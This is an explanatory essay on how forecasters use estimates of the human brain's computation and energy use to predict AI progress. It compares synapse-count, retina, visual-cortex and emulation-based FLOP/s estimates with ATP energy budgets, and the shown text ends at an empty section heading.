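# Brain Efficiency as Evidence for AI Forecasts: Energy, Computation and What to Count

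## What brains and AI models are being compared on, and why forecasters do it

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a phone charger delivers. Brain efficiency is the relation between what a brain can do and the energy and computation it uses to do it. AI forecasters study it because the brain is a physical object that performs every intellectual task people perform, so its resources ought to be some guide to the size of computer that could do the same.

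Two opposite conclusions circulate. On one view AI must still be far from human ability, because its machines burn so much power. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, put the power of the largest supercomputer at more than a million times the brain's, and added that the machine "does not yet approximate human intelligence". Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, had already gone further and concluded that energy alone makes a superintelligence highly unlikely on present chip designs. (Coggan signed both papers, so they are not quite two independent votes.)

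The other view is that human-level ability must require few resources, because the brain achieves it with so few. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on the computation an equally able AI needs. He gives 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He presents this estimate as a feeling he could easily change, and he assumes that somebody already knows how to build such an AI and has spent a few years tuning it.

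In their more optimistic calculation, Stiefel and Coggan estimate that outdoing a single human brain would take about 10¹⁵ watts. A gaming PC draws less than about a thousand watts. This trillion-fold gap is far larger than any disagreement about neurons, and most of it comes from comparing different things.

### Neurons, spikes and ATP

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ nerve cells, or neurons. A neuron signals to others with a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a fibre and out along its branches. Each branch ends at a synapse, the junction with another neuron, and the brain has some 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event. Many estimates of the brain's computation start by counting synaptic events.

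All this runs on ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy inside cells. Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane use ATP to push sodium out and pull potassium in, which maintains a voltage of about 60 millivolts across the membrane. Spikes and synaptic events let ions flow back, and the pumps then restore the balance. Chiel and colleagues list synaptic activity among the largest uses of energy in neurons. But silent neurons also need their pumps to stay ready to respond, and the brain uses energy to maintain its support cells, so its 20 watts do not directly measure how much it computes.

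### Rates and totals

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers in a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Similarly, a joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is one joule per second. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day, a little under half a kilowatt-hour.

Watts and FLOP/s measure rates, while joules and FLOP measure totals. Dividing a total by a rate gives a time, so comparing a training run's megawatt-hours with the brain's 20 watts requires specifying how long the brain runs. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both total computation and computation per second, which makes the two easy to confuse. The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends FLOP for the total and FLOP/s for the rate. A petaflop/s-day is a total, although it sounds like a speed. It equals 10¹⁵ FLOP/s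 sustained for 86,400 seconds, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Stiefel and Coggan started their calculation from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, whose supercomputer drew about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. Scaling up by neuron count gave them 2.7 gigawatts for a simulated human brain, against the 12 watts they assume for a real one. But the simulation took more than eight hours to produce one second of brain activity, making it about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. The comparison therefore has to be in energy used per second of brain activity, which is about 7.8 × 10¹³ joules for the machine and 12 joules for the brain, a ratio of 6.5 × 10¹².

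Stiefel and Coggan do correct for the slowness, but they apply the correction to a ratio of 9 × 10⁸. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10⁸, so their result is about four times too high. With the error corrected, their single superhuman brain still needs about two hundred times the generating capacity of the United States. If the argument is wrong, it is because it assumes that an AI has to do what the Blue Brain simulation did.

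### Running, training and paying for the power

The question "how much does it take to match a brain?" can refer to three quantities. The first is the computation needed to run a finished system at a useful speed, which is a rate, measured in FLOP/s. The second is the computation needed to train the system, meaning to adjust it on data until it can do its tasks, which is a total, measured in FLOP. The third is the energy needed for either, which also depends on how many FLOP the machine performs per joule.

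Training a model can take far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. A V100 chip, which then cost about $10,000 and did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, could in principle classify 10,000 pictures a second with that network. Training the network on the same chip at full speed would take 28 hours.

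Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. At Frontier's efficiency, that much computation would draw about 12 kilowatts, some 600 times what the brain uses, and the electricity would cost about $1.25 an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Because a machine can be hundreds of times less efficient than a brain and still be cheap to run, energy inefficiency alone is poor evidence that AI is far off.

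Public arguments often mix these questions. A 2023 commentary in Fortune compared one brain's 20 watts with the electricity used by the whole ChatGPT service, which it estimated to equal the consumption of 175,000 people, without dividing by the number of users. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, objected to a different mismatch. According to Futurism, he said it was unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with what a human spends on "one inference query" (inference is the running of a trained model), because training a human takes twenty years of food. He wanted to compare the energy per answer once both are trained, and he thought AI had probably caught up on that measure.

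Altman is right to compare like with like, but whether AI has caught up depends on the task. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Altman's 2025 figure of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT query. That is about 1,200 joules, or what a 20-watt brain uses in one minute. By that figure, the model uses less energy on any question that would take a person more than a minute, provided it answers as well. The figure predates GPT-5, though, and harder queries use more energy. Altman also wanted to count the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived as part of human training. Human training can be counted from birth or from our ancestors, and the choice can change a training comparison by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

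### Enough is not the same as necessary

Even a well-matched comparison with the brain can only show that some amount of computation is enough, not the minimum needed. Carlsmith's shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to someone who wants to build a bridge and wonders whether they have enough bricks. The only bridge they know is the old one across the river. By studying it, they may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how many fewer would do.

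Stiefel and Coggan treat an amount of computation that would be sufficient for human-level intelligence as if it were necessary. They hold that equal intelligence requires computation of equal complexity, though they allow that a looser imitation of the brain might need a thousand times less, a saving that would not change their conclusion. But copying a system in detail can take far more computation than doing its job. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy struggled to make it run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC. Copies that were merely good enough to play the games, with some patches and a few wrong pixels, had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Nobody knows the equivalent saving for a brain, but the computation needed for a molecule-level simulation is about the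 worst available guide to the minimum.

The upper-bound argument is sounder, but it still has weak points. The estimated FLOP/s are enough only "given the right software", and the brain's example doesn't show how to write that software. Byrnes grants that the brain's algorithm may suit neurons much better than it suits chips, or the reverse. Carlsmith also assumes enough memory and bandwidth, without which a processor sits idle waiting for data. The brain's power use doesn't carry over to silicon, because it shows only that living tissue can do the job on 20 watts.

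### Hardware dates and the software objection

The classic forecasts estimated when computers would be as powerful as the brain and expected human-level AI at around that date. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected $1,000 machines of that power in the 2020s.

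Moravec backed this up with the chess computer Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of a brain's estimated computing power and had just beaten Garry Kasparov. That fits if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent source for that fraction. His better evidence came from robotics, where programs could track a white line on computers that ran a million instructions per second and follow a road on computers a hundred times faster.

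The inventor Ray Kurzweil arrived at a similar date, although his estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times larger. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expects $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He allows 10¹⁹ for a simulation that captures the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. Both men thought computing power was by then doubling about every year. At that pace, an error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate shifts the date by less than seven years, and an error of a factor of 1,000 shifts it by only about ten.

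The hardware half of this held up rather well. By 2020 the V100 offered Moravec's rate at about ten times his price (treating an instruction and a FLOP as roughly equal). The standard objection was that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing until somebody writes the software. Moravec answered that computing power set the pace of AI. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with our understanding of it growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he never gives a timeline for the software's progress or compares it with the hardware's, so he doesn't show that the software would arrive in time.

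Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses an imagined dialogue with Moravec to object to forecasting AI from comparisons with the brain. He argues that the computing power needed to build an AI depends on how much people know about building one, and that biology doesn't show how one varies with the other. He also argues that if matching the brain's computation gave a date for AI, matching its energy use would too, so AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. I think the first objection is very hard to answer. The second is weaker than it looks, because getting 20 watts to a computer was never what held AI back, whereas Moravec had some evidence that computing speed was.

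Machine learning allows a more exact statement of the software objection: developers need hardware to train a system as well as to run it. Moravec partly anticipated this when he imagined factory supercomputers doing the training for robots with a thousandth of their computing power. Carlsmith notes that this version of the objection at least lets forecasters quantify part of the software problem, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Training consists largely of running a system repeatedly (AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about five million games), so forecasters can also use a guess at the FLOP/s needed to run a brain-like system to help guess the FLOP needed to train one.

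### The order of work

A forecaster who uses the brain in this way goes through five steps.

1. Estimate the FLOP/s sufficient to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. This is the brain compute estimate.
2. Check it against the energy supply. If the operations in the estimate would cost brain tissue more than 20 watts, something in the estimate is wrong.
3. Decide what to count. Some of the brain's activity may have nothing to do with intelligence, and the share left after removing it is the retained fraction, f. Byrnes guesses that processing such as smell accounts for a factor of about two, which would make f one half. A discount can only remove activity that the first step counted.
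4. Compare the result with AI models, setting running against running and training against training, at the same task and the same quality.
5. Enter the result into a forecast, together with a projection of how much computation developers will be able to afford. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which drew on Carlsmith's work, came out at a 50% chance by 2052 of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's, as the essay *Biological Anchors* reports.

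## Estimating the brain's computation from its neurons and synapses

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is still the most thorough. He consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and compared several estimation methods. The one he trusts most, which he calls the mechanistic method, multiplies the number of events in the brain by the FLOP needed to reproduce each. Most other published estimates are cruder versions of the same calculation, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because a flaw in the basic approach would make them all wrong.

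### Counting synaptic events

The method is based on the idea that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signalling would therefore perform as the brain does, even if it left out most of the chemistry. It would need FLOP/s to simulate transmission at synapses, determine whether each neuron fires, and reproduce learning and any other kinds of signal.

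The estimate for synaptic transmission starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The average rate at which spikes arrive at each synapse is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, giving most weight to the brain's energy supply, which could not support a much higher average. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

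Many older estimates assume too high a firing rate. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second comes from 10¹⁴ connections that each act 200 times a second, which is closer to a neuron's maximum firing rate than to the average. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Kurzweil's synapse count gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and his hundredfold disagreement with Moravec disappears.

The next input is the FLOP per synaptic event. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the weight of that synapse. This addition takes one FLOP, which can be low-precision, since one study put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits. In real synapses, ion channels open and close over some 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that reproducing this takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith uses 100 as his high figure to cover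 Sarpeshkar's 40 and anything it may have missed. Synaptic transmission then needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Firing, learning and the rest

The computation inside neurons isn't negligible, even though the brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, because a simulation has to do it much more often. The estimate for synapses counts computation only when a spike arrives, which is once a second at most. Simulations of neurons usually update each cell every millisecond or so, whether or not anything has happened. Updating a thousand times more often roughly offsets the smaller number of neurons.

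The cost then depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit of the kind AI networks use, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the currents through the membrane | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network fitted to a detailed model of one cortical cell | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

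Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic neuron model, are more detailed than necessary, so he uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ here as well. Simple models predict the behavior of real neurons fairly well in some conditions. In one review, they reproduced 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing of inputs before they reach it. Nobody knows, also, how accurate a model must be to replace real neurons without impairing the brain's performance.

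Candidate models of learning need a small to moderate amount of computation. A Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on both sides of it, takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Models that give each synapse several interacting variables, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, might multiply that computation by 2 to 30. Some changes are also too slow to add much computation. Over two weeks, for example, adult mice replace only 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, and calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

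Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for other kinds of signals. Glia, the brain's support cells, seem to process some information, but they are only about as numerous as neurons and use far less energy. Neuropeptides are a slower class of chemical messenger, and it takes about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them. The case for leaving out electrical junctions between neurons is weaker. If a simulation had to update them every millisecond, they would need to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to add little to the total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

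Carlsmith says the low and high choices behind the overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s are "neither principled nor fully independent", so the range is not a confidence interval. He started from one FLOP per synaptic event and asked what an extra factor of 100 would cover. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹, a bound he bases partly on physical limits on computing. A forecaster who uses 10¹⁵ as a point estimate ignores a long upper tail, since Carlsmith's stated odds allow up to half of the probability to lie above that figure.

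### Scaling up from the eye, and from supercomputers

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain. Moravec used this method to make an estimate from the retina. But besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash doesn't occur, and dampens vision during rapid eye movements.

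Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends down the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that two of these networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses. Scaling up by these factors gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain from the networks, compared with 10¹² to 10¹⁵ from Moravec's figure.

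Most of that gap probably exists because the networks' designers aimed for accuracy and had no reason to make them small. The computation per cell also depends on how many cells a network predicts at once, which has little to do with biology. One of the two networks needs 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell if it predicts about ten cells, but only 10⁷ if it predicts 2,500, because the cells share nearly all of the computation.

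Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier from 2019, sorts pictures into a thousand categories about as well as people do, using 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up, Carlsmith tries values from 0.3% to 10% for the share of the visual cortex that does the same task. He also multiplies the network's computation by 10 to 1,000, because human vision copes better with odd angles and unfamiliar settings, though he admits that the 1,000 is arbitrary. The resulting estimates run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

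That is nearly the mechanistic range, but it comes from two made-up factors. The visual cortex also does more than classify pictures. In a recording of 307 neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the image on the screen accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. Carlsmith compares the exercise to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He treats the result as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is not far too low, which seems about right.

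The communication method estimates the brain's computation by comparing how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer follows links through a large random network. It treated each neuron as a point, each synapse as a link and each synaptic event as one link followed, and estimated that the brain runs at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

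This calculation is less independent than it looks, because the brain's TEPS figure is itself a count of synaptic events. It amounts to the mechanistic method with about 550 FLOP per event, a multiplier that comes from the design of supercomputers and not from neurons. Another version compares the brain with a single V100 chip. The chip moves data perhaps ten times faster than the brain over short distances and 300 times faster over long ones, which suggests that its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at least match the brain's computation. But the brain's synapses hold as much data as thousands of V100s, and comparing memory instead raises the estimate by a factor of thousands. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and puts little weight on them.

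The mechanistic estimate should get most of the weight, with the other two methods used as rough checks. Averaging all three as if they were three measurements would be a mistake.

### The case for a lower number

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts the mechanistic method but lowers its inputs. He narrows the count to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second and allows one FLOP for each. One FLOP may be too many, because in one model he finds plausible, the synapses and branches of a cortical neuron do little more than combine inputs with logical ANDs and ORs, which take much less than a FLOP.

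He then argues that simulating neurons, like emulating a console, takes more computation than is needed to do what they do. Carlsmith gives a similar example with numbers. A V100 GPU has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at 10⁹ clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the actual figure of 10¹⁴.

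On these grounds, Byrnes would divide the estimate for the brain by about 100, though he acknowledges that he has no justification for that number. His figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s doesn't include this division, so he regards it as more than enough. The RTX 4090 graphics card in his gaming PC can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3,000 times higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects they had a less capable and less efficient AI in mind.

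Some biological evidence supports a reduction. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably. Recordings suggest that activity in local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A program that could track those ten quantities directly might not need to simulate individual neurons. Carlsmith ranks this possibility first for further study, and he finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall than those for higher ones.

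The V100 example shows that an overcount can be huge, but not how large it is for a brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, and failed to recover how it processes information. Neuroscientists have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. It may be possible to do what the brain does with less computation than a count of its neurons and synapses implies, but nobody has yet shown how.

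Whether a brain's worth of AI fits on one machine depends as much on memory as on speed. Byrnes estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information that cannot be compressed further. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the RTX 4090's memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the card's memory.

Synapses could easily outnumber the bits they store. If one learned fact is used in a thousand different calculations, the brain may need a thousand synapses to supply it to them all, whereas a computer can store it once and look it up each time. But lookups take time, and programmers often store redundant copies to make a program faster. So even if Byrnes is right about how much the brain has learned, a fast machine might need more than 12.5 gigabytes of memory, and a forecast should not use that figure as the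 memory requirement.

### Dendrites and the case for a higher number

Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, the branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Dendrites can combine nearby inputs in ways other than simple addition, and can fire spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites fired spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body. Simple models leave out both effects because they treat dendrites as wires.

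In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure how complicated a neuron is. They fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron and looked for an artificial network that would give the same outputs millisecond by millisecond. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. When they removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors. Carlsmith calculates that the large network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons.

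He takes the result seriously but doesn't give it much weight by itself. The researchers say that a smaller network might do as well. They also tried to predict the exact voltage and the timing of each spike, and the brain's performance may not depend on that much detail. And a system can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Predicting a hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

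Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a large pyramidal cell. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are small cells with few synapses. Counting only cortical neurons lowers the total to 3 × 10²⁰, which is still far above Carlsmith's range.

Dario Amodei, who was then advising Carlsmith's employer and now heads Anthropic, suggested a reason to think that dendrites add little computation. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold that takes ten FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead split among ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there cannot be more of them than there are inputs, so the total can grow at most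 about elevenfold.

The argument that dendrites add little computation works if the program processes all 1,000 of a neuron's inputs at every step. Carlsmith's synapse estimate instead counts computation only when a spike arrives at a synapse. If each input fires once per second, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the same neuron has 100 branches and the program has to apply each branch's ten-FLOP threshold every millisecond, the branches take 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. So whether dendrites add much computation depends less on their shape than on whether a program can skip branches that are receiving no input.

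### Sparse events on dense hardware

The mechanistic method assumes that a synapse does no computation between spikes, but today's AI chips work differently. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, and it multiplies the zeros along with the rest. The chip company Cerebras has estimated that 50% to 98% of the multiplications in deep learning are wasted on zeros.

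The waste could be worse for a brain-like network. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and each neuron connects to a tenth of the neurons it could reach locally. A full grid then has 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero. If the card updates the grid 100 times a second, it performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, of which only about 10¹⁴ are useful, or about one per synapse.

Skipping the zeros makes memory bandwidth the bottleneck. For each synaptic event, the card must fetch that synapse's weight, which takes about one byte, so 10¹⁴ events a second require 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes a second, so running the network would take about a hundred cards. Processing the zeros and skipping them are alternative ways to run the same network, so a forecaster should use either the factor of 1,000 for the first or the factor of 100 for the second, and should not multiply them together.

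The objection is sound for anyone who plans to copy the brain's wiring onto a graphics card. It has less force against Byrnes, who expects programmers to keep the brain's algorithm but not its wiring. For instance, where the brain represents an idea by activating a scattered set of neurons, a program could use a serial number. The disagreement again depends on whether the big simplification exists. In a forecast, it is cleaner to keep the brain compute estimate in useful FLOP/s and enter the hardware's efficiency as a separate factor, which new chip designs may improve.

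### Estimates from brain emulation

Some of the highest published estimates come from people who want to emulate a brain, which means copying its workings in software at a chosen level of detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed the computation required at each level, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations, through 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, to 10⁴³ for tracking the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a workshop on emulation, a self-selected group, thought the necessary detail lay between the spiking network and a model of the cell's metabolism, which requires 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

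Later researchers gave similar estimates for similar levels of detail. In 2009, an IBM group estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2018, Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, estimated that a molecular simulation would take 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s.

Emulation researchers often update every synapse at every time step. Updating 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, which already exceeds Carlsmith's range. These researchers also include detail for reasons unrelated to performing tasks, such as testing drugs or preserving a particular person's mind. Their figures can serve as ceilings for an AI forecast, but using one as the central estimate would count detail that the tasks don't require.

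### One calculation, three sets of assumptions

In the table below, the mechanistic method's total is the product of the first three inputs plus 10¹¹ neurons times the fourth. The low and high values are Carlsmith's, with a single figure per synaptic event covering both transmission and learning. The last column shows how far the total moves when that row's input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

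| Input | Low | Middle | High | Total (FLOP/s) if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ to 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ to 4.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| FLOP/s inside each neuron | 100 | 13,000 | 1.2 million | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **2 × 10¹³** | **2.2 × 10¹⁵** | **2.2 × 10¹⁷** | |

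The computation inside the neuron changes the total by a factor of more than a hundred, while the synapse count and the firing rate, which account for most of the disagreement among older estimates, each change it by less than a factor of three. Using Beniaguev's network in that row raises the total to 2 × 10²¹, about a million times the middle case.

The estimates depend heavily on how often the program has to update each neuron or synapse. Solving the Hodgkin-Huxley equations continuously, the high value in the fourth row, takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar assumes that the program only needs to solve them for one millisecond each time a neuron fires, which takes 1,200 FLOP. At 0.3 spikes per second, the total is 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, over 3,000 times less. Updating every synapse each millisecond, at the middle value of ten FLOP per update, would instead raise the total to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.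 To narrow the range, a forecaster therefore needs evidence on how much a neuron computes between spikes, since a better count of synapses would hardly change the answer.

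## Estimating what the brain's energy is spent on

To check a brain compute estimate against the energy supply, a forecaster needs to know how much energy a spike uses and how much the brain has left for spikes. Neuroscientists work out both using energy budgets, which disagree widely. For human cortex, signalling accounts for 13% of the energy in one budget and 70% in another.

Signalling energy is the energy spent on spikes, synaptic transmission and restoring the ion balance afterwards. Non-signalling energy is spent on maintaining the resting potential (the voltage a silent neuron holds across its membrane) and on housekeeping such as making proteins and fats. Some researchers count the resting potential as signalling, so their percentages need converting before they can be compared with others.

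### From ions to ATP

An energy budget starts with the sodium ions that enter a neuron when it fires. The charge needed to produce a spike determines the minimum number of ions. This charge equals the change in voltage times the membrane's capacitance, which grows with the membrane's area. Pumps use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they push back out, so dividing the number of ions by three and multiplying by the firing rate gives the rate of ATP use.

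Attwell and Laughlin (2001) did this for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. Grey matter is the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They calculated the minimum sodium entry and multiplied it by four, a factor taken from the squid's giant axon, or output fibre. In that axon, potassium starts to leave while sodium is still coming in, so the two currents partly cancel and the cell has to admit extra sodium. The passage quoted in *ATP molecules to be hydrolyzed to initiate the action potential*, an entry in the BioNumbers online database of biological quantities, gives the result as 1.15 × 10⁹ sodium ions per spike, or 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP.

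The same spike also uses 3.28 × 10⁸ ATP at the synapses it reaches. At the four spikes a second that Attwell and Laughlin assumed, and with the resting potential included, a neuron uses 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP per second, a total that appears in BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents*. Spikes use 47% of this energy, the effects of glutamate (the main excitatory transmitter) on receiving neurons 34%, the resting potential 13% and glutamate recycling 3%. Most of the remaining 3% is due to calcium entering the sending side of the synapse, which the 2022 review *Synapses* includes in its version of the budget. These figures exclude housekeeping.

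The factor of four turned out to be too high for mammals. Recordings published in 2009 showed that sodium and potassium currents overlap much less in mammalian neurons than in squid neurons, and that a pyramidal cell in the cortex admits only 24% more sodium than the minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) therefore uses 1.24 instead of 4.

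With that change, a spike uses about 1.2 × 10⁸ ATP, and the neuron's total falls by a third, to about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP per second. The other items use as much energy as before, so each is now a larger share of the total. Receptors on the receiving side of synapses account for 50%, spikes 21%, resting potentials 20%, transmitter release 5% and recycling 4%.

Researchers can check such a sum against the tissue's measured glucose use. They inject a radioactive relative of glucose, which cells take up but cannot fully break down, so it accumulates wherever glucose use is high. By this measure, rat grey matter uses the equivalent of 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. The items in Howarth and colleagues' budget add up to about 20 without housekeeping. They assumed that housekeeping takes a quarter of all energy, which raises the prediction to 27, and they suspect that it also explains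 most of the remaining gap. If it explains all of the gap, housekeeping takes between 38% and 59% of the total, not a quarter.

The shares also differ between regions. In the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, Howarth and colleagues estimate that resting potentials use 54% of the same kind of budget and spikes only 17%. Resting potentials use so much because there are 274 granule cells for every Purkinje cell, the cerebellum's large output neuron, and each granule cell has to keep a very long, thin axon charged. A granule cell uses only about a sixtieth of the energy of a Purkinje cell, but together granule cells use 67% of the total and Purkinje cells 15%. A percentage for "the brain" therefore depends on how much of each tissue it covers.

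### From glucose to synaptic events

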